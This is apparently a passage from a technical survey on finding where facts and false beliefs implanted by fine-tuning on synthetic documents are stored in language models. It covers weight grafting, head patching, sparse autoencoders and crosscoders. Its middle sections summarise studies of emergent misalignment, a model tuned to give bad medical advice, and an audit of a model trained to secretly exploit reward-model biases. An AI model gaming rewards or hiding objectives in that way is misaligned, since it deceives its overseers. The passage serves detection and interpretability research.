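This makes grafting convenient for SDF models, although Nief and colleagues used full fine-tuning. They tested GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which are all fairly small. The facts were about actors who had appeared together in a film. For each of three datasets, they generated 1,000 sets of details, such as two actors, a film title and a release year. They put these into five article-style templates and five question-and-answer templates.

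One dataset had invented films with real actors, and another had invented films with invented actors. The third used real films and real actors but shuffled which actors were in which films, so that Keanu Reeves might star in *The Departed* alongside Meryl Streep. The third dataset is the closest to an implanted false belief, because the model may already have learned who was really in the film.

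### Two routes to the answer

The main test prompt had the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and the model had to supply the other actor. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. They began by grafting all the weights at some positions and none at others, using the dataset of invented films and real actors.

| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
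|---|---|
| First actor's name only | Partial recovery in some cases, reaching 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token only | Partial recovery in some cases, reaching 53% in Gemma |
| First actor's name and last token | Full or nearly full recovery in all four models |
| Everything except those two positions | Close to zero in all four, like the original models |
| Everything except the first actor's name | Better than the last token alone, except in Gemma |
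| Everything except the last token | Close to zero, except in GPT-2 XL |

The fully fine-tuned Gemma model scored 100%, so its last token alone accounted for about half of the performance. The first route in the table is subject enrichment, as in the work of Geva and colleagues. The weights used at the actor's name add information about the co-star there, and the original model's ordinary machinery can sometimes read it. The other route is last-token retrieval, in which the fine-tuned weights find the answer just before the model has to produce it, even though the actor's name has gone through the original weights. (Nief and colleagues call this "recall", a word that has another meaning here.)

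The results support the existence of both routes, but "sufficient" may be too strong a word for either, since even the best single-route result in the table failed on nearly half the prompts. Other positions also contributed. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, adding the words between the name and the last token gave much better results than the last token alone, and Nief and colleagues did not work out why.

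They checked whether the last position mattered only because it held the preposition in "starred in a movie with". A question-and-answer prompt that ended in "An actor named" gave similar results, so the position seems to matter more than the word. They also used the fine-tuned model's token embeddings at the grafted positions, so the change at an actor's name can include a new starting vector for the name as well as changes to the layers above it.

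The top-5 measure is generous. In one Gemma example with only the last token grafted, the correct name, Elizabeth, counted as a success because it ranked fourth, though its probability was 4% and Julie's was 49.5%. Nief and colleagues chose the measure partly because a sentence like this can continue in several reasonable ways and names can split into tokens differently. When they required the correct token to rank higher, the overall pattern stayed the same but the single routes looked weaker.

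The shuffled-film dataset gave similar results to the others, which suggests that the two routes are not limited to invented people and films. But "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" has many true answers, and a model can learn another one without giving up any of them. An implanted false belief has to compete with the original answer. A cake recipe, for example, normally gives one temperature, so if 350 ranked first and 450 fourth, a top-5 score would count the implant as successful even though the model still recommended 350 °F. The difference between the logits for 450 and 350 is a better measure for the cake claim.

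The training recipe may also affect how strong each route is alone. Fine-tuning on so much synthetic text damaged the models' other knowledge, so Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with a learning rate ten times lower and ordinary text mixed in. Both routes still appeared, but each was weaker alone. SDF also mixes in ordinary text, so an SDF model may depend more on the two routes working together.

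### How redundant routes look in the results

A researcher can compare grafts across models by calculating the recovered share:

R = (A_graft − A_pre) / (A_ft − A_pre)

A is the accuracy on the test prompts. R is 0 if the graft does no better than the original model and 1 if it does as well as the fully fine-tuned one. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Accuracy | Recovered share |
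|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5% | 0.00 |
| All (fine-tuned model) | 95% | 1.00 |
| Subject only | 77% | 0.80 |
| Last token only | 68% | 0.70 |
| Subject and last token | 95% | 1.00 |
| Everything except the subject | 68% | 0.70 |
| Everything except the last token | 77% | 0.80 |
| Everything except both | 5% | 0.00 |

For the subject alone, R = (77 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 0.80. A researcher who ran only this test might conclude that the weights acting at the subject store the fact. Testing only the last token would give nearly as strong evidence that the weights acting there store it instead.

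Removing the fine-tuned weights from one position at a time would be misleading in another way. The drop is only 0.30 for the subject and 0.20 for the last token. Neither position looks necessary, because the other compensates. Only the last row shows that the model needs the fine-tuned weights in at least one of them.

The two single shares add up to 1.50, which is a sign of overlap. Out of every 100 prompts, the subject graft works on 77 and the last-token graft works on 68, so at least 45 prompts work with either. If the single shares had been 0.10 each and the combined share 1.00, the two positions would instead be steps in one process, with each depending on the other.

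The shares are averages, so the result for each prompt is worth keeping. The model could use subject enrichment on half of the prompts and last-token retrieval on the other half, with no redundancy, and the shares would be 0.50, 0.50 and 1.00.

R can also be calculated from the logit difference between 450 and 350 on a single prompt. R is unreliable when the original and fine-tuned models score nearly the same, because the denominator is close to zero. Claims about events after the knowledge cutoff are the most likely to cause this problem, since the original model may already lean towards them. R can exceed 1. In one test on Gemma, Nief and colleagues found that grafting some parts of a layer worked better than grafting all of it.

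### Separating the task from the fact

Fine-tuning on sentences about co-stars teaches a model both how to complete this type of sentence and which actors appeared together. A graft that recovers the answer could carry either or both. To separate them, Nief and colleagues used the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A starred in a movie with B" generally doesn't learn to complete "B starred in a movie with".

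Researchers trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order and another on the same pairs in both orders. Both models learned the type of sentence, but only the second could complete it in the reversed order. The researchers then moved components from the second model into the first at the last token.

In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which tokens the layer reads, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix, O, converts the result into a vector for the residual stream. In Gemma and Llama, grafting the O matrices and MLP layers from the last quarter of the network recovered most of the performance. Adding the rest of the attention weights made little difference. Grafting the MLP layers without the O matrices lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Good results required both matrices in each MLP layer, so the fact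 couldn't be assigned to just the one that reads from the residual stream or the one that writes to it.

Nief and colleagues also combined three models: the original, a task model that had learned the same type of sentence about different actors, and a relation model that had learned the actual pairs. At the last token, in the upper half of the network, they took the query, key and value matrices from the task model and the O matrices and MLP layers from the relation model. At the first actor's name, they grafted only parts of the task model. When they grafted its attention there, the combined model reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Grafting its MLP layers there instead gave about the same result as grafting nothing.

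This is good evidence that late O matrices and MLP layers can hold specific facts learned in fine-tuning, because the other grafted components came from a model that had never seen these pairs. It also shows that recalling a fact can depend on weights that don't contain it, since the late layers were less able to retrieve the answer without suitable attention at the actor's name and at the last token.

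The result seems to conflict with Geva and colleagues' finding that attention is mainly responsible for extracting an answer. Nief and colleagues think the difference arises because switching off a component also destroys information passing through it, while grafting leaves earlier computations in place. The choice of models may also matter. Last-token retrieval was much weaker in GPT-2 XL, which both groups studied, than in Gemma or Llama, and GPT-2 XL had the strongest enrichment route. A 70-billion-parameter model may not follow either pattern.

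For the cake claim, the task model could be the same-topic control, whose documents never give an oven temperature. A researcher could combine the attention weights from this control with the late O matrices and MLP layers from the SDF model. If the combined model preferred 450 °F, the temperature would probably be stored in those late layers. If it didn't, the fact might be stored in earlier layers, or retrieving it might require the SDF model's attention changes.

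### Copying attention heads between models

Patching activations between the original and fine-tuned models is often simpler than changing weights token by token, especially as a first search. Both models read the same prompt, and the researcher copies the output of one attention head from the original model into the fine-tuned one. If the preference for 450 °F weakens, that head is worth examining further. With a LoRA model, the researcher can get the original activations by running the same model with the adapter switched off.

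A small informal experiment tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to give bad medical advice. The search ranked 784 attention heads and 224 groups of MLP neurons by how much the adapter had changed them, then patched only 200 of them, one at a time. It built up a set from the most effective of these, rejecting additions that lowered the model's score on unrelated science questions too much. The final set contained 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. Copying their outputs from the original model raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, compared with 30 for the original model.

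A repeat with Llama 3.1 8B raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original. At first, the search stopped too early because a limit tuned on Qwen was too strict for Llama. The samples were small, with one training run per model, and another language model judged the answers. Giving bad advice is also a broader behaviour than repeating one false claim. The chosen heads raised the score on the science questions too, so part of the improvement may have had little to do with medicine.

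Although the adapter in this experiment changed an MLP matrix, the search selected only attention heads. Those heads were good places to interrupt the behaviour, but they may only have been passing on the output of the altered MLP layers. Head patching can therefore narrow down the candidates with little compute, but weight grafting is still needed to find out which of them contribute something learned in fine-tuning.

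### From one sentence to a whole belief

The cake belief involves many more claims than a fact about a pair of actors. Its universe context includes several pieces of bad baking advice, and the documents describe their consequences for recipes, ovens and kitchens. The components that retrieve 450 °F may play no part in retrieving the advice to use frozen butter. A researcher could check by finding the smallest graft that recovers the temperature claim and testing it on the others. If it recovers them all, they probably share some storage. If it recovers only the temperature, the belief is stored in more than one place.

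A model may need further components to answer questions about a claim's consequences. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied models that had learned facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and could then say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. They distinguish components that store the new fact as a weight change from components that query it and derive its consequences. The model already learned to use the second kind in pretraining, so comparing weights before and after fine-tuning could miss them. They also found that a model can learn facts in both early and late layers, and that the two lead to different kinds of generalisation. A graft that makes the model say "450" might therefore not change its answers to questions about oven wear.

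Facts that a model can state reliably still differ in how far it can use them. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls a fact "active" in a given task if it supports generalisation beyond its own recall, and "inert" if it doesn't. In one test, a model that has learned to answer "crab" for Paris must give the same answer for Munich, another European city. Across eleven models and 70 relations, success depended strongly on whether a linear classifier could read the relevant fact, such as the continent, from the model's representation of the subject before fine-tuning. These facts came from pretraining, so the result may not carry over to implanted ones, but it is a reason to test grafts on more than direct questions.

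The method is harder to apply to longer answers. The prompt "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" has one last token before the answer. But a model estimating a bakery's maintenance budget may write hundreds of tokens, and each is the last token when the model chooses the next. A mask that covers all of them uses the fine-tuned weights for most of the reasoning, so it doesn't locate the fact precisely. Also, once the model has written "450 °F" in its working, it can read the figure from the text instead of retrieving it from the weights. A researcher could handle this by grafting only until the figure first appears, then letting the original model finish the estimate.

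## Searching one sparse autoencoder for features of the implanted fact

Weight grafting can narrow the cake claim to certain weights and token positions, but it doesn't show what those weights add to the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder sometimes can. Suppose the SDF model has a feature that is active just before the model gives a baking temperature, and the passages that activate this feature most are about very hot ovens. The researcher then has a hypothesis about what changed as well as where. This hypothesis needs careful testing, because features are easy to find and easy to mislabel.

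### Choosing the dictionary

The researcher can use an SAE trained on the original model or train a new one on the SDF model. Using an existing SAE takes less compute and lets the researcher directly compare activations of the same features in both models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text, and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning. They expected a brief fine-tuning run to leave most of the model's representations similar.

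The toy dictionary from the introduction can show what happens when an existing dictionary has no direction for the new fact. Give the residual stream a fourth coordinate that none of the four features reads or writes, and measure how much of each activation the SAE fails to rebuild:

error share = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

All the numbers below are invented.

| Prompt and model | Activation before the answer | "Oven settings" feature | Error share |
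|---|---|---|---|
| Cake temperature, original | (1.8, 2.4, 0, 0.3) | 3.0 | 0.09 / 9.09 = 1% |
| Cake temperature, SDF | (1.8, 2.4, 0, 1.5) | 3.0 | 2.25 / 11.25 = 20% |
| Roast chicken temperature, original | (1.8, 2.4, 0, 0.3) | 3.0 | 0.09 / 9.09 = 1% |
| Roast chicken temperature, SDF | (1.8, 2.4, 0, 0.7) | 3.0 | 0.49 / 9.49 = 5% |

Every feature has the same activation in both models, so a search for changed features would find nothing. But the error share rises by 19 points on the cake prompt and 4 on the chicken prompt, so general effects of fine-tuning don't explain 15 points of the rise on the cake prompt.

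A larger error doesn't prove that the missing part concerns temperature. To test this, the researcher can replace the SDF model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model finish its answer. If its preference for 450 °F disappears while its other answers hardly change, the dictionary lacks something the model uses to answer the cake question. SAEs have lost useful information before. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes to detect harmful requests and reported in 2025 that probes trained on SAE reconstructions did significantly worse on new kinds of data than probes trained on the full activations.

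A small error doesn't guarantee a feature for the claim either. The original model already represents cakes, hot ovens and the number 450, and fine-tuning may only have linked them. The matching features can also be quite general. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used SAEs trained on ordinary web text and chats, with nothing added about topics censored in China. A question about symbols used to remember June 4, 1989 activated features related to protests, which indicate the subject but not the answer.

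If the original SAE is inadequate, the researcher can continue training it on activations from the SDF model. Smith and colleagues tried this with chat data and also trained SAEs from scratch. The two methods worked about equally well, so they recommend starting from an SAE trained on pretraining text and fine-tuning it on a little chat data. For the cake claim, the extra training text would need to include enough baking questions, because SAEs tend to miss rare features and the temperature of a cake is a rare topic in general text.

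Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make the new dictionary more useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than SAEs for base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting generated text, so it makes sense to search both dictionaries. Another option, covered in the next section, is to train one dictionary on both models together.

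### Ranking the features

The grafting results suggest looking at the word "cake" and at the last token before the answer. A search at the last token should include at least one late layer, because the late layers were important for last-token retrieval in Gemma and Llama, and an SAE in the middle of the network can't detect anything that later layers add.

The procedure is then:

1. Write prompts that ask for the cake temperature in different ways, along with matched prompts about other foods and unrelated subjects.
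2. Run exactly the same text through both models, stopping before the temperature. If each model writes its own answer, features for "450" will be active in one and not the other simply because the texts differ.
3. Record each feature's activation at each chosen position.
4. Rank the features by how much they changed, and keep both the largest increases and the largest decreases.
5. Read the passages that activate the top features, and propose a label for each.
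6. Ablate and steer the features to see whether they affect the answer.

A simple difference between the SDF model and the original will put general baking features near the top. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) deals with a similar problem by comparing a misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain. Changes caused by the domain then cancel out. For the cake claim, the equivalent is the same-topic control. The score for feature i could be

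sᵢ = [f̄ᵢ(SDF, cake) − f̄ᵢ(control, cake)] − [f̄ᵢ(SDF, other) − f̄ᵢ(control, other)]

where f̄ᵢ is its mean activation on that group of prompts. The second bracket removes features that are more active in the SDF model on everything.

Averaging a feature's activation over all the tokens in a prompt works well for a property that persists throughout a text, such as sarcasm, but it can hide a feature for a fact. A feature that is active at only one token in a 40-token prompt, with a value of 3.0, averages 0.075. Keeping the positions separate avoids this.

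If the passages used to label features include the synthetic documents, a general feature for oven temperatures could be most active on sentences about 450 °F cakes and get a label that repeats the claim. *Censored LLMs* removed passages containing sensitive keywords from the text it used to explain features, so that the explanations wouldn't reveal the secret. A researcher can likewise leave out the synthetic documents, and should read passages that activate the feature weakly as well as strongly.

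### Ablating and steering

Ablation removes a feature's contribution, and steering adds some of its direction:

ablation: x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

steering: x′ = x + αdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's unit-length direction and α is the steering strength. Both formulas leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Replacing the whole activation with an edited reconstruction would mix the feature's effect with the effect of that error.

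Any large enough change to an activation can alter the model's answer, so each test needs random features as controls. The controls should be about as active as the tested features on the same prompts, and the test and control interventions should change the activation by vectors of the same length. If the researcher ablates ten features together, each control should also be a set of ten. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) requires a random control of matched rank for its interventions, because a model can pack many overlapping features into the same space.

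If a feature carries the claim, adding it to the original model should raise logit(450) − logit(350), and ablating it in the SDF model should lower that difference. The effects of these interventions on other prompts help narrow down the explanation.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ablation weakens 450 on cake questions and changes little else | The feature carries something specific to the claim |
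| Ablation also disrupts answers about bread and roast chicken | It is a general feature for oven temperatures |
| Steering makes 450 likelier after almost any prompt | It promotes the number, whatever the subject |
| Steering weakens 350 without favouring 450 | It makes the model inaccurate or damages its output |

These tests can still mislead, because steering can change an answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, a and b. Fine-tuning changed a from 0 to 2 on cake prompts, but a has no effect on later layers. Through those layers, b adds 3b to the logit difference, but b is always 0 on these prompts. The SAE has a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8).

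On a cake prompt, the feature's activation is 0 in the original model and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the SDF model, so it ranks as changed. Adding 1.2 times the feature's direction to the original model's activation gives (0.72, 0.96), which raises the logit difference by 3 × 0.96 = 2.88. Ablating the feature in the SDF model lowers the difference by the same amount. Both interventions affect the answer by changing b, but b is 0 in the SDF model's unmodified activation, where the feature is active because of a. The SDF model's preference for 450 °F therefore can't come from this activation.

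Random controls may miss this problem, since few random features will happen to affect b. Copying the SDF model's whole activation into the original model exposes it, because the copied activation is (2, 0) and the answer doesn't change. When steering along one direction changes the answer but copying the whole activation doesn't, the researcher should suspect an artificial route, unless the effect also requires changes at other positions.

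### Two searches that found something

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) studied a model trained on synthetic documents about supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One example was a bias towards recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these biases, and it then also exploited others described only in the documents. Four teams investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke odd behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

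This is encouraging, because the features came from a model trained with SDF. But the documents described dozens of biases on a single theme, and the auditors succeeded if they found the theme. For a researcher studying the cake claim, finding a feature for reward models is equivalent to finding one for baking, which is a theme the researcher already knows. Marks later wrote that searching the training data by meaning had proved a good baseline to compare with the SAE in the audit, and that the data was easier to understand without interpretability than the team had realised.

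In OpenAI's study of persona features, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues searched for the cause of a broad change in behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 requests in each. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, a change known as emergent misalignment. The researchers ranked features by their average increase in activation on 44 test prompts and steered with the top 1,000. They adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that controlled misalignment best.

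The strongest feature, "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others concerned sarcasm or fiction. None represented a particular piece of false advice, but this is only weak evidence that no such feature exists, because the search was unlikely to find one. The test questions were mostly about other subjects, the ranking averaged over nine models trained on different data, and the final selection kept only features that affected misalignment.

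One of the study's ten features was active on sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. If a similar feature became more active when the SDF model recommended 450 °F, the model might be treating the advice as a joke or a role. Reality drift might also change features for fiction. Steering with the "sarcasm/satire" feature made GPT-4o give more factually incorrect answers, so to identify the implanted claim, an intervention has to make a model favour 450 °F in particular, not just stop it from saying 350 °F.

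Training checkpoints could also help. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the training examples were incorrect, although the misalignment score was still 0%. A feature for the cake claim might likewise appear before the model reliably gives the new answer. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues caution that their case was easy because the behaviour was known and prominent and the fine-tuning run was short.

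### Features compared with neurons

A researcher could skip the SAE and study individual neurons, the units inside an MLP layer. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with SAE features in *The Knowledge Microscope*, using facts that Gemma 2 models had learned in pretraining. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models, and measured the relative drop in the probability of the correct answer after ablation.

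| Measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability lost, features after the MLP layer | 85% | 84% |
| Probability lost, neurons | 45% | 43% |
| Interpretability score, features after the MLP layer | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Interpretability score, neurons | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The interpretability score is the correlation between a unit's real activations and the activations another language model predicted for it. Ablating one feature after the MLP layer removed about 60% of the probability, roughly three times the effect of ablating one neuron. In a separate comparison, ablating random directions removed only 3–5%.

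Chen and colleagues also tested something closer to an implanted fact. They fine-tuned the models on 1,500 invented pieces of private information, such as social security numbers, then used either features or neurons to choose which MLP weights to set to zero. When they used features, the models failed to answer about 80% of the original questions and 70% of reworded ones, compared with about 65% and 25% when they used neurons. The weights chosen using features mattered across different wordings, which suggests that facts learned in fine-tuning can be accessed through an SAE.

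Editing features evidently removed more than the private information, though it did much less damage than editing neurons. The models still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly after the feature edit, compared with about 20% after the neuron edit. Chen and colleagues also chose the features that were most active on each fact, and a very active feature can be essential to an answer without being about that fact. For example, a general feature for oven temperatures could be essential to the cake answer. These results favour features over neurons as a starting point, but the same-topic controls are still needed.

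### Features that divide or disappear

Dictionary size affects which features the autoencoder learns. A small dictionary might have one feature for oven temperatures, while a larger one might have separate features for the temperatures used for cakes, bread and meat. This is called feature splitting, and it can spread the change caused by SDF over several features, none of which ranks very high. Ablating features with similar directions as a group is a reasonable precaution.

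Feature absorption occurs when a specific feature includes the direction of a more general one, so the general feature stays inactive where one would expect it to be active. The sparsity penalty caused this in the toy dictionary, where "oven settings in recipes" was active and "baking" wasn't. Someone who checked only the "baking" feature would wrongly conclude that the model wasn't representing baking.

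Matryoshka SAEs learn general and specific features at several dictionary sizes at once. Smith and colleagues credit them with substantial progress on absorption, but these SAEs may still miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Matryoshka and two other types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of active features at a time, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

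### Different features from different seeds

Training an SAE twice on the same data can produce different dictionaries if the random starting weights differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. TopK SAEs varied more across seeds than ReLU SAEs, so although they recovered the most features in the artificial test, they may also be less repeatable.

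Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more favourable account. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the SAE's reconstruction quality and most of its effect on the model's predictions.

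Unstable features were active on fewer tokens than stable ones (0.18% compared with 0.44%) and more often matched word fragments or punctuation. They weren't just noise, though, because the unstable features from one run together covered much the same region of activation space as those from another, even though the individual directions differed. A feature for the implanted cake fact is likely to be rare, so it may also be unstable. Failing to find it in a second SAE may only mean that the second SAE divided the same region differently. Ablating the whole region in both SAEs would be a better test than looking for an exact match.

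### Convincing labels in random networks

A feature can have a clear label without representing anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Another language model wrote explanations of the features, and these often scored about as well as explanations of features from the trained models, especially for larger models. Random networks can preserve patterns in the text, such as which words occur.

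Features in the random networks tended to be active on one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks were active on a wider range. A researcher can therefore check how many different tokens activate a candidate, because a feature that is active only on "450" could appear in a network that had learned nothing about cakes.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs with a partly random dictionary, leaving the language model intact. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these SAEs scored close to normal ones in interpretability (0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs), in how well single features detected known concepts (0.69 and 0.72) and in editing specific information (0.73 and 0.72). One version kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. This still allows a direction to have a similarity of 0.6 with something meaningful, whereas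 two random directions in Gemma 2 2B would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence for any particular label, though the experiment doesn't show that trained features are meaningless.

### Simpler methods can do better

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs were useful for detecting harmful requests, including disguised requests unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes, which use the whole activation, were almost perfect. A probe based on one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on new kinds of requests. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods could match SAEs at tasks such as spotting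 misleading patterns in a dataset.

Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment wasn't a fair test of how well SAEs break activations into concepts, because even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers than an ordinary probe, which can combine as many concepts as it needs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a large gap still suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept, and that the team had also considered failures on other tasks. Both sides thought SAEs could be useful for generating hypotheses. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's later move towards methods it can test on practical tasks.

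A simpler method for the cake claim is to subtract the control model's average activation from the SDF model's and use the difference as a direction. This doesn't require an SAE, and it can include changes that an old SAE leaves in its error term. If that direction controls the answer better than the best SAE features do, the SAE is useful mainly for suggesting what the direction contains.

### Trying to prove a label wrong

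A feature that separates two kinds of text may respond to a few words that happen to distinguish them. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026), using features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text.

They suggest that the sparsity penalty itself favours such cues. Suppose an activation contains a cue of size 3 in one direction and a richer pattern, also of total size 3, spread over 100 other directions, with a typical size of 0.3 in each. If the dictionary directions are at right angles and λ = 1, the penalty reduces every component by 0.5 and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue shrinks to 2.5, while about nine in ten components of the richer pattern disappear. For an implanted belief, the cue might be the string "450", and the richer pattern might be everything the model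 has learned about why cakes supposedly need that much heat.

The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, with 100 candidate features in each. Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This noticeably activated 45–90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. They gave a sample of the remaining features to Gemini 3 Pro, which looked for text without reasoning that activated the feature and for paraphrased reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 sampled features passed this test.

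That is a strict standard, since a feature can track reasoning fairly well and still have a few exceptions. Ma and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out reasoning spread across many features, or features that mix reasoning with simpler cues. Their tests are still easy to adapt. For a feature labelled "cakes bake at 450 °F", a researcher could:

- insert "450", "oven" and "cake" separately into unrelated text and check whether the feature becomes active
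- write recipes that use 450 °F correctly, such as for pizza
- express the claim as "about 230 °C" or "a hundred degrees hotter than most recipes suggest"
- translate it into a language that didn't appear in the synthetic documents
- describe a cake baked at 450 °F as burnt, to see whether the feature distinguishes mentioning the temperature from recommending it

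## Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

A dictionary trained on one model can miss what fine-tuning added, or describe it only with features that already existed. Model diffing instead analyses both models together on the same text. Some methods learn a joint dictionary from the two models, and others subtract one model's activations from the other's. For the cake claim, the hope is that the comparison will remove everything the models share and leave something related to 450 °F.

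### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder. In its model-diffing form, it is a sparse autoencoder that reads an activation from each model and rebuilds both:

f = ReLU(W_pre x_pre + W_ft x_ft + b_enc)

x̂_pre = D_pre f + b_pre

x̂_ft = D_ft f + b_ft

Each feature has one activation, fᵢ, but two directions, one for the original model (dᵢ,pre) and one for the fine-tuned model (dᵢ,ft). Training minimises

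‖x_pre − x̂_pre‖² + ‖x_ft − x̂_ft‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,pre‖ + ‖dᵢ,ft‖)

The directions don't have a fixed length here. The penalty includes their lengths because training could otherwise avoid it by making the activations tiny and the directions long. If a feature helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, its direction in the original model serves no purpose and the penalty shrinks it. The relative decoder norm measures this:

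Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ,ft‖ / (‖dᵢ,pre‖ + ‖dᵢ,ft‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that the models share the feature. A value near 1 suggests that fine-tuning created it, and a value near 0 suggests that fine-tuning removed it.

The toy activations from the previous section show how this works. On the cake prompt, the original model's activation was (1.8, 2.4, 0, 0.3) and the SDF model's was (1.8, 2.4, 0, 1.5). The old dictionary left the change in the fourth coordinate in its error term. A crosscoder could represent both activations exactly with two features:

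| Feature | Activation | Direction in original model | Direction in SDF model | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven settings in recipes | 3.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Not yet labelled | 1.5 | (0, 0, 0, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.83 |

The second feature is the one to investigate. It still needs a label, and the value of 0.83 means only that the property is stronger in the SDF model.

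Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, base-only and fine-tuned-only, with 4,000 to 5,000 in each of the two single-model groups. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the single-model features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such features tend to be active on a lot of text and to respond to several unrelated things.

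Almost all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. An implanted fact could well have the same effect. If a feature for "the right temperature for a cake" pushed towards 350 in one model and 450 in the other, its two directions could still have equal lengths, and R would be exactly 0.5. A search for the cake claim should therefore rank features by the angle between their directions as well as by R.

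They also suspect that crosscoders are most useful when fine-tuning takes a large amount of compute relative to pretraining. SDF takes very little, which favours applying an existing SAE to both models. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, describes an intermediate method. The researcher takes an SAE from the original model, continues training it after the model is fine-tuned, and tracks how each feature changes.

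### Two ways a shared feature can look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the sparsity penalty can make R misleading.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty removes a direction that the original model uses. In the toy example, the unlabelled feature has a direction of length 0.2 in the original model. With λ = 1, keeping this direction adds 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 to the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.3² = 0.09 to the reconstruction error, so training will drop it. R then rises from 0.83 to 1, and a property that was weak in the original model appears to be new.

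In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into separate features. Suppose both models represent a concept with size 2. A shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two separate features, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model, have a total penalty of (2 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 4. Because the penalties are equal, the penalty term doesn't push the crosscoder towards the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with one base-only and one chat-only feature pointing in exactly the same direction.

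Their test for both problems, latent scaling, checks whether a supposedly new feature helps to explain the original model's activations. For feature i, it finds the multiplier β that makes β fᵢ dᵢ,ft fit each model's activations best, then takes the ratio

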